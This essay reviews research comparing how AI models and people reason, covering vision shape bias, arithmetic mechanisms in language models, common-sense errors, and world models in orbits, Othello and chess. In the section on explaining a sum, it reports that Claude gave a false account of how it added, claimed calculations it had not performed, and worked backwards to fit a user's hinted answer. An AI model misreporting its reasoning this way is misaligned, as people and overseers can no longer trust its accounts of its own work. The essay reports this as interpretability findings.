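The obvious defence against adversarial images is to include them in training. Networks trained this way rely on shape more often, but Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that the more strongly they were trained, the worse they performed on images with ordinary distortions. Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to imitate how people take in a scene at several scales. Their network receives noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. An alteration meant to fool the network would then have to work at every scale at once, which should make it more visible to people. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence was not robust.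 The noise and the way of combining predictions had mainly made it hard for attackers to work out how to change the pixels, and attacks designed to get round this succeeded.

Other researchers have changed the order in which a network sees things. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour. For *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of how human vision matures up to age 25 and applied the same schedule to a network's training pictures. Each round of training represented one to four months of life, depending on the version. They tested the finished networks on sharp pictures.

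An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 34% of conflict pictures by shape. One version of the schedule raised this to 70% and also improved accuracy slightly, from 63% to 65%. Another reached 83% but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and a third reached 90%, within the human range. The networks also resisted adversarial images better, with accuracy under one strong attack rising from 11% to 39%. Contrast mattered more than sharpness, since maturing contrast alone gave a shape score of 73% and maturing sharpness alone gave 41%. The effect was weaker when the same conditions came in random order. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), which used videos and a similar progression in colour and sharpness, also reports better resistance to corrupted images.

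Lu and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the older remedy of training on restyled images. They tested networks on scenes whose overall layout forms a simple shape, which people spot easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape 9% of the time. A network trained on restyled images reached only 14%, despite its high score on conflict pictures. The best network trained on a child-like schedule reached 36%. A network can therefore learn to ignore texture without learning to assemble a shape from its parts.

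If researchers know which cue they want a network to ignore, they can aim at it directly. Fel and colleagues used a set of bird pictures in which every water bird appeared on water and every land bird on land, so the labels gave the network no reason to prefer the bird to the background. To find how the network represents the background, they showed it 64 other birds, each on both backgrounds, and took the average difference in its internal activity. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. During training they added a penalty that grows with the effect of that direction on the network's answer:

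total loss = classification loss + λ × (effect of the background direction)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They then tested the network on all four combinations of bird and background. In the worst of these, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 51.6%, and the various forms of the penalty raised it to between 93% and 97.7%.

When the researchers kept the direction fixed, training moved the background information to a different direction, where the penalty had no effect, so they recalculated the direction every 100 steps. Under some forms of the penalty, the network still represented the background clearly but no longer based its answer on it. Training on human similarity judgements, by contrast, changes how a network arranges its concepts in general, without targeting one cue.

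Someone has to identify the cue before the penalty can be applied, and the people who build a medical classifier may not know which cues it uses. For the X-rays with chest drains, Fel and colleagues had a language model inspect 120 of the features that best separated the two groups of patients and score how likely each was to mark something other than the disease. It picked out the drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the borders of the images. Several forms of the penalty then matched or exceeded the 56.0% that balanced training had achieved, and nobody had to label the drains to find the direction.

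## Do language models solve problems the way people do?

Researchers can test a language model by changing its input, as they do with image models. They can also change its internal activity while it produces an answer, which gives more direct evidence of how it solves a problem. Addition is the best-studied case, partly because schools teach an explicit procedure that researchers can compare with the model's method.

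### How a model adds 36 and 59

A child who adds 36 and 59 in columns first adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. The child then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, gets the same answer without writing out any steps. The company's researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognisable, and traced which features influenced which others.

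Researchers found that a language model used two parallel paths to add two numbers. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but if the estimate narrows the answer to the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the estimate can be rough as long as its range includes the true sum.

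This method uses the estimate to get the tens digit right, instead of carrying a 1 as in column addition. The two methods should also produce different errors. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, but an estimate that is off by ten could produce either 85 or 105.

The parts of the method are familiar. Most people have memorized that 6 and 9 make 15, and shoppers often estimate totals. But schools don't teach people to work out a rough estimate and an exact last digit in parallel and then combine them. The researchers also found the "6 plus 9" feature active outside arithmetic exercises, for example in academic references, where the year of a journal volume follows from the volume number and the year the journal began.

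Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools.

### Rules of thumb and rotating dials

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four other models, including Llama 3 8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They used patching, which replaces one component's activity with its activity from a different problem, to see how much the answer depends on that component. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, could reproduce most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

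Several such rules together can pick out an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose a second neuron favours results ending in 8 and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158. Real neurons add a little to the scores of certain numbers rather than excluding the others, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer.

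Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising answers and following an algorithm. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, while accuracy on other problems fell less. The rules were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage of training the researchers examined. When a model got a problem wrong, no fewer rules applied, but they gave the right answer slightly less support.

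Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to a single method. In the three models they studied, the representation of a number combines a position on a line with positions on several circles, like clock hands that turn at different speeds. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* lies at an angle of 360° × *a*/*T*. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. For 36 + 59 this gives:

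| Period of circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies | Gap between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 | 72° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 | 36° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 | 3.6° |

The circle with period 100 is almost enough to identify the answer, but 95 lies only 3.6° from 94 and 96, so a little noise could make them hard to tell apart. Circles with shorter periods prevent this by placing neighbouring numbers far apart. A full turn doesn't change a position on a circle, so the last digit comes out right without a carry.

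To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's representation with a reconstruction made only from the line and the circles. In the model they studied most closely, the reconstruction had about 86% of the original's effect on the right answer to an addition problem, but only 66% for multiplication by 1.5. They could not isolate the step that adds the angles, and they say the models may also use other methods.

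Much of the apparent conflict between the two accounts is a difference in description. A neuron that favours results ending in 5 responds to one position on the circle with period 10, and a neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 responds to a stretch of the line. The bag of heuristics could therefore be the clock method described one neuron at a time. Claude's two paths also fit, since the path that computes the last digit corresponds to the circles and the path that estimates the answer corresponds to the line.

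Researchers still disagree about how general the method is. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as only part of the mechanism. They studied all four basic arithmetic operations and found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that one. This suggests that the model uses a separate collection of rules for each kind of problem.

Some evidence also seems to favour the school method. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a version of Llama 3 8B. By layer 19 of 32, the classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether an addition problem involved a carry. However, the two numbers being added determine whether there is a carry, so a classifier might detect it even if the model never uses it. The total also became readable at about the same depth, although column addition requires the carries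 before the total.

Llama 3 reads any whole number up to 999 as a single token, so it never receives the digits separately. This is one reason not to expect it to use column addition. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### Adding months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. The model represents the months as a circle of twelve, so it could also find the answer by moving six places around that circle.

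They showed this by copying part of the model's internal activity from one problem to another. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer February to questions about other months, about as often as it normally gets such questions right. In the other direction, activity from the August question made the model complete an unrelated addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114, but never made the name of a month more likely.

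In one layer of a language model, the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do much of the adding for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and without those two the model tends to shift towards neighbouring answers.

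The result supports the clock account and shows that the method is more general than "bag of heuristics" suggests, at least for small sums in this model. Each neuron still responds to a simple pattern, as Nikankin and colleagues found, but together the neurons can add even when the input doesn't look like arithmetic. The result isn't evidence about other models or about multiplication.

Some people would also turn August into 8, add 6 and subtract 12, although others count on their fingers. So a person might use the model's overall plan, but not its method of addition. The model correctly answered 82% of questions about periods of up to a year, and most of its errors came when the answer fell after December. When it got a question wrong, it had often added correctly but failed to turn the total back into a month. For questions it got wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, copying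 the activity into an addition problem produced the right total in 63% of attempts.

### Explaining a sum and doing it

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. On this account, the human text supplied the right answers but no record of how to reach them in a single step, so the model had to find its own method.

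People also misreport how they reach their answers. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged four pairs of stockings without being told that the pairs were identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. So if a language model gives a false account of how it solved a problem, that alone doesn't show that it thinks differently from people.

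The gap between explaining and doing may still be wider in models than in people. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the two abilities usually go together in people, which is why a teacher who hears a good explanation expects good work. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When the researchers asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

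An explanation written before the answer can be part of the calculation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation when Anthropic found no sign of one in its internal activity. If the user hinted at an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

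### Steps that people would recognise

Other traces look much more like human reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activates features for Texas and then answers Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. Claude also plans rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

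Queloz and Beckmann discuss a medical example from the same research. Claude read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The trace ran from her symptoms to this suggestion through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question had not mentioned. Suppressing those features changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that Claude had also represented as possible diagnoses. A doctor might well reason the same way.

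People often write these steps down, unlike the steps of mental arithmetic. A text that mentions Dallas and Austin is likely to mention Texas too, and medical texts name the disease that links one symptom to another. Language models may therefore learn human methods best when the methods appear in the text, although a few traces from one model can't establish this. Even in the Dallas example, Claude also has a link from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

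### Errors that people would rarely make

A model's errors give some evidence about its method even when nobody can examine its internals. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested models that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Given "The doctor was paid by the actor", the models usually accepted that "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, and in the training data such pairs nearly always did follow. This shortcut is similar to the grass one, and so was the remedy. The errors largely disappeared when the researchers added suitable counterexamples to the training data.

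*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could decode messages in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The cipher is equally easy to undo in both cases, so the model was evidently relying partly on how likely the sentence was. In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 92% on the likeliest messages and 47% on the least likely, so reasoning had raised accuracy a great deal but had not removed the gap.

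A more recent example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive there to wash my car? All four chatbots in the original post advised walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five consistently answered correctly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked seven models whose probabilities they could read directly whether to walk or drive to a car wash. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated ln(*P*<sub>walk</sub> / *P*<sub>drive</sub>), which is positive when the model gives walking the higher probability. For comparison, they asked the same question about a coffee shop. The car-wash score fell with distance along much the same curve as the coffee-shop score, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount.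 It would have been negative at every distance if the need for the car had decided the answer. Six of the seven models favoured walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was 0.9. The car wash shifted the curve by about −2.5, which leaves −1.6, or odds of roughly 5 to 1 in favour of driving. Its answer depended on the same two considerations as the other models' answers, but with a different balance between them.

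A model could also get the question right by always recommending the car. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in two versions, one with a hidden constraint and one with a small edit that removes it. For example, changing a couch to a lamp makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only scenarios in which the edit reversed people's preferred action. The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the action that the constraint requires. A model that always chose it would have a difference of zero between the two versions.

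| | Constraint present | Constraint removed | Difference, from unrounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because their judgements were also used to choose which scenarios to keep. All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. A test with only the first version of each scenario, where the constraint is present, would therefore have overstated every model's performance.

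The models still had the most trouble with constraints of the car-wash type, where something has to be present at the destination. Across the ten models, 73% of answers were right, compared with at least 92% for every other type. GPT-5.4 answered 47% correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 got almost all of them right. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. The study used the versions available in July 2026, and several developers have released newer ones since.

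Asking the models to think step by step, list the preconditions or break down the goal hardly helped. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model reliably improved the difference between the two versions, and only by 4 points. Another prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most salient resource was missing, raised the rate at which DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints by 31 points.

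Li and colleagues present these results as facts about behaviour, not about internal computation. People do better on the paired scenarios than nine of the ten models, but the study tested the effect of distance only on models, so it does not show that people ignore distance once they notice that the car is needed.

### Errors that people make too

Other errors resemble those people make. The argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. People often reject such arguments because they don't believe the conclusion, and they accept invalid arguments for conclusions they do believe. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models three kinds of reasoning problem. Both were more accurate when a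 problem's content supported the correct inference. The models' confidence was also related to how long people took to answer.

The resemblance was weaker on a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, which asks which cards someone must turn over to check a rule. People did much worse on it than large models did, and the two made different mistakes.

The fact that models and people make the same error does not show where the models got it. They could have copied it from human writing, which contains plenty of bad arguments for popular conclusions. But any learner with limited resources might come to judge arguments by how believable their conclusions are, because in ordinary life a believable conclusion usually is more likely to be true. Training a model on text with the bad arguments removed would help separate these explanations.

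Queloz and Beckmann describe research that found a set of components in language models that correctly classify such arguments by their logical form. Other components respond to whether the content is plausible, and they can outweigh the first set. Some psychologists explain the human error similarly, as a contest between quick intuition and slower reasoning. The similarity is suggestive but very general, and the components could work quite differently from anything in a brain.

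### Many mechanisms, one answer

Queloz and Beckmann think this kind of competition is typical of language models, and call it polyphony. They compare a model to a jury that deliberates for several days, with new jurors each day. The jurors read the notes on a shared table and add their own. Some have relevant expertise, while others only count how often a name comes up. Nobody presides, but the jury has to return one verdict on the last day. The days correspond to the model's layers, and the notes to the internal activity each layer passes on.

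Language models sometimes need several mechanisms to work together, as in Claude's addition, but in other cases any one of several is enough. Researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task on its own. They found multiple sets with little overlap, and no single connection was essential. A model can also contain a reliable mechanism that is outweighed by others. On a task of balancing parentheses, strengthening the reliable components raised some models' accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

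A model's answer doesn't prove whether it has a sound method. The model may have one and still answer wrongly because another mechanism outweighed it, or it can answer correctly by relying on something else. In another experiment, GPT-2 learned to reliably tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, but it relied on the names of actors that happened to appear with good or bad reviews in its training data. Changing the name often reversed its classification.

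Evidence from inside a model can also mislead researchers. If they find a sound mechanism and later find it inactive, they may wrongly assume that no other sound mechanism has replaced it. They may also find a crude rule and conclude that the model used nothing better to reach its answer. A rule that estimates a sum as "around 92" is crude by itself, but it is part of a method that gets 36 + 59 exactly right.

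Queloz and Beckmann accept that brains also use many mechanisms at once, but argue that people coordinate theirs well enough for us to treat each person as having a single understanding of a subject. People do this partly by writing things down, checking their work and explaining it to others. On this view, models differ from people more in how reliably they coordinate their mechanisms than in having many of them.

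The idea explains a wide range of results, perhaps too easily. If a model may contain both good and bad mechanisms for any task, the idea is compatible with both success and failure. It can be tested only when researchers identify a particular mechanism and predict what will happen when they strengthen or suppress it. They have done this mostly in small or older models, and Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that the largest models are too complex to reverse-engineer in full.

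An unfamiliar method can also be effective. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Mathematicians can accept the result without knowing whether Claude searched for it as they would have. A doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis from a model has no such checker, and so has more reason to care how the model reached it.

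## Does predicting a sequence reveal the rules behind it?

We can also test what a model has learned by giving it a new task that is easy for anyone who knows the rules behind its training data. Planets make a good test case. Johannes Kepler found that they move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to cannonballs and tides. A network could learn to predict orbits as Kepler did without learning anything like Newton's law.

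### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from an invented solar system with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and used each bin as a token. On new solar systems, the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

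Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to output this force for the planets of our own solar system, giving it the right answer at 1% of the points. Its answers at the other points were poor.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of test systems, and none was Newton's law. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. As a check, the researchers applied the same search to a simple method that was given the true masses, positions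 and velocities and looked up the two most similar cases. The search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the network was the same for every sample, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when it is fitting noise. The five formulas are good evidence that the answers did not come from a single law, but much weaker evidence that the network contained five laws.

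In a smaller test, three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's path and the size of the force at ten points, but weren't told that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. Such models can state Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

### What a model assumes by default

The force test covers only one quantity. Vafa and colleagues' more general test, the inductive bias probe, looks at how a model generalises from small sets of examples. The researchers first choose the states that they think matter. They make many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each, and compare the copies' answers to new inputs. Two measures summarise the result:

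- Respecting state: inputs in the same state should get the same answer.
- Distinguishing state: inputs in different states should not get the same answer more often than their labels happen to coincide.

Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move right, move left or stay. Input A is "right, stay" and input B is "right, right, left", and both end at position 2. Input C is "right, right" and input D is "right, right, stay", and both end at position 3. Each of four small datasets randomly labels every position 0 or 1. Each group of four digits in the table shows how the four fine-tuned copies might label one input.

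| What the model goes by | A | B | C | D | Agreement, same position | Agreement, different positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0011 | 0011 | 0101 | 0101 | 100% | 50% |
| Last move | 0011 | 0101 | 0110 | 0011 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Which moves are legal next | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 100% | 100% |

The model in the first row is ideal, because two random labels match half the time. The second does not respect state, because it treats A and B differently even though they end in the same place. The third respects state and would predict legal moves perfectly, but it cannot distinguish positions 2 and 3, because all three moves are legal at both.

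Vafa and colleagues convert such figures into scores where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On a line of five positions, their transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older design that carries a memory from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. For orbits, where states vary continuously, they compare degrees of similarity instead. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

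### Which assumptions lead to Newton?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to choices in the set-up, including the use of bins. A transformer starts with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the network Vafa and colleagues trained, a linear function of these codes explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, which Liu and colleagues consider too rough for working out distances.

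Using plain numbers for the coordinates solves that problem, but small errors then compound, and the predicted planet may fly off or fall into the sun. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding noise to the past positions during training, similar to Pomerleau's use of shifted camera images.

The number of past positions the network could see mattered most. Newton's law needs only two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (Δ*t*)² × *GM* × current / *r*³,

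where *M* is the star's mass and Δ*t* is the time between observations. Suppose a planet circles at distance 1, with *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was last at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity it would carry on in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimals.

A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve, and it seems to have done so. Linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, explained 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions but only about 90% of the variation in the force. For a network given two positions, they explained 99.9% for the force and about 90% for the ellipse. The network given 100 positions also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.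 Training that rewards only prediction would therefore favour fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, over calculating the force, as Newton did.

These results show that a transformer can learn to represent forces, so the original failure was not due to a limit of the architecture. But someone who restricts the network to two positions already knows an important part of Newton's physics. The restriction works because every star in these simulations has the same mass. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' data had different masses, and the strength of a star's pull cannot be worked out from two positions of its planet. Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from linear probes, so it does not show that the network would use forces in a new task. The network that fits ellipses is also not very alien, since Kepler fitted ellipses to the orbits of planets.

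Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and added only a linear probe. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear formula applied to the raw inputs. After they fine-tuned the whole network on forces, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance. The researchers attribute this to narrow data, in which every star had the same mass.

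That could explain the failure on our solar system, which has one star. It explains the five strange formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues found those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems whose stars differed. The two groups also ask different questions, since a network may contain information about force, as Internò and colleagues found, without relying on it when it learns something new.

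### A board inside the network

Some of the best evidence that a network can learn the state behind a sequence comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, such as C4, and no information about the board or the rules.

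The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible openings, the rate rose only to 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result. They then trained a probe to predict what was on each square from the network's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe of an untrained network.

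To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe's output changed for one square. The network's predicted legal moves then changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position. Had the predictions stayed the same, the average would have been 2.68. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

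The network encodes discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, whereas a person would describe them as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe classified only about 75% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, but 99.6% as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to that player. This encoding suits a network that predicts both players' moves, because the rules depend on who owns each disc, not on its colour. Adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity was enough to change a disc's owner in this encoding.

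Later tests mostly support these findings. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven different language models trained on Othello learned the board's layout. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checked how much a probe could get right from the list of moves alone. The "mine" and "yours" reading passed this check, but knowing which squares were occupied was enough to explain the linear probe's results for black and white. In *MetaOthello* (2026), networks learned more than one version of the game, and edits based on one version's board also steered their moves in another.

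The board representation does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Several mechanisms seem to contribute to one answer, as with addition in language models.

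### Accurate directions, impossible streets

An earlier paper by Vafa and other colleagues, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), tested transformers trained on routes through New York. The models gave accurate directions between places they had not seen paired in training. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes was incoherent and included streets that do not exist.

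The models could do well with such a map because most junctions allow the same few turns. A stricter test uses two routes that reach the same junction on the way to the same destination. Any valid continuation of one route should also be valid for the other. A model trained on random drives scored 100% on this test when the continuations were one turn long, but 50% when they were longer.

Othello-GPT did better on the same tests. When the researchers replaced one of its moves with another legal one, almost all of its later moves were still legal. A version trained on championship games failed immediately. An unexpected move or turn takes the model away from familiar sequences, much as a steering error does to a cloned driver.

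### Readable, but not used

The results for Othello seem to conflict. Probes can read nearly the whole board from a transformer trained on the game, but Vafa and colleagues' transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training did not improve either score.

A probe can succeed where the inductive bias test fails because it is trained on more examples. Suppose a network's internal representation contains one number that varies by 10 with the last move and another that varies by 0.1 with the position. A probe trained on millions of examples will give the second number a large weight, because only that number predicts the position. When the network is fine-tuned on 100 examples, the last move may fit the labels by luck. A rule based on the last move also needs a weight only a hundredth as large, so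 fine-tuning is likely to produce that rule first.

Vafa and colleagues found signs that their Othello models rely on which moves are legal rather than on the full board. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Next-move training had rewarded only the distinctions that affect the next move.

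The inductive bias test can miss useful knowledge too. Vafa and colleagues also trained the models to identify which colour had more discs. The transformer with earlier Othello training was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without it. The earlier training helped with a sensible question about the board, even though it had not improved the scores on small datasets with random labels.

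Successful probes can mislead in the opposite way, by finding information that a network doesn't use or didn't learn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the Othello board even from a one-layer network. But according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), shallow Othello networks do not use this representation to choose moves. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports formulas that read a pendulum's energy from untrained networks with a correlation of up to 0.908. The paper's stronger evidence came from intervening on trained networks. A frictionless pendulum keeps its energy, and these networks approximately preserved a quantity related to it. Correcting the drift in that quantity improved every trained network's predictions 50 steps ahead, whereas random corrections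 of the same kind usually made them worse.

A network may also have learned a rule but fail to apply it because it misidentifies the situation. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six video generators on simulated lamps hanging from a shaking ceiling. A pendulum takes about 7% longer to complete a swing at 60 degrees than at 10. Five of the six models reproduced this, although the effect made up less than 1% of the motion in training. But when given a single picture of an object about to be released at 60 degrees, only one of these five reliably made it swing. The other four needed two seconds of earlier motion, so a test that used only still pictures would have missed what they had learned.

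### Chess with and without human games

Chess helps separate the effects of human data on what a network learns from the effects of the task itself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero had the rules built in and learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used probes to find many human chess concepts in its internal activity, including ones about material and king safety. AlphaZero did not need human games to learn these concepts, which seem to be useful to very different learners trying to win at chess, as the idea of natural latents would suggest. But a probe can find only the concepts that researchers look for, so the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's play depends on concepts that people lack.

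Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster strength without searching ahead. Ruoss and colleagues had trained it on positions from 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess, using move scores from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, as the training targets.

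Chess960 shuffles the starting order of the pieces on the back row, and the transformer plays it at closer to amateur level. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six human concepts on ordinary positions and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and type of probe. The best probe's accuracy fell from 84% to 72% for knight outposts, which are strong squares where enemy pawns cannot easily attack the knight.

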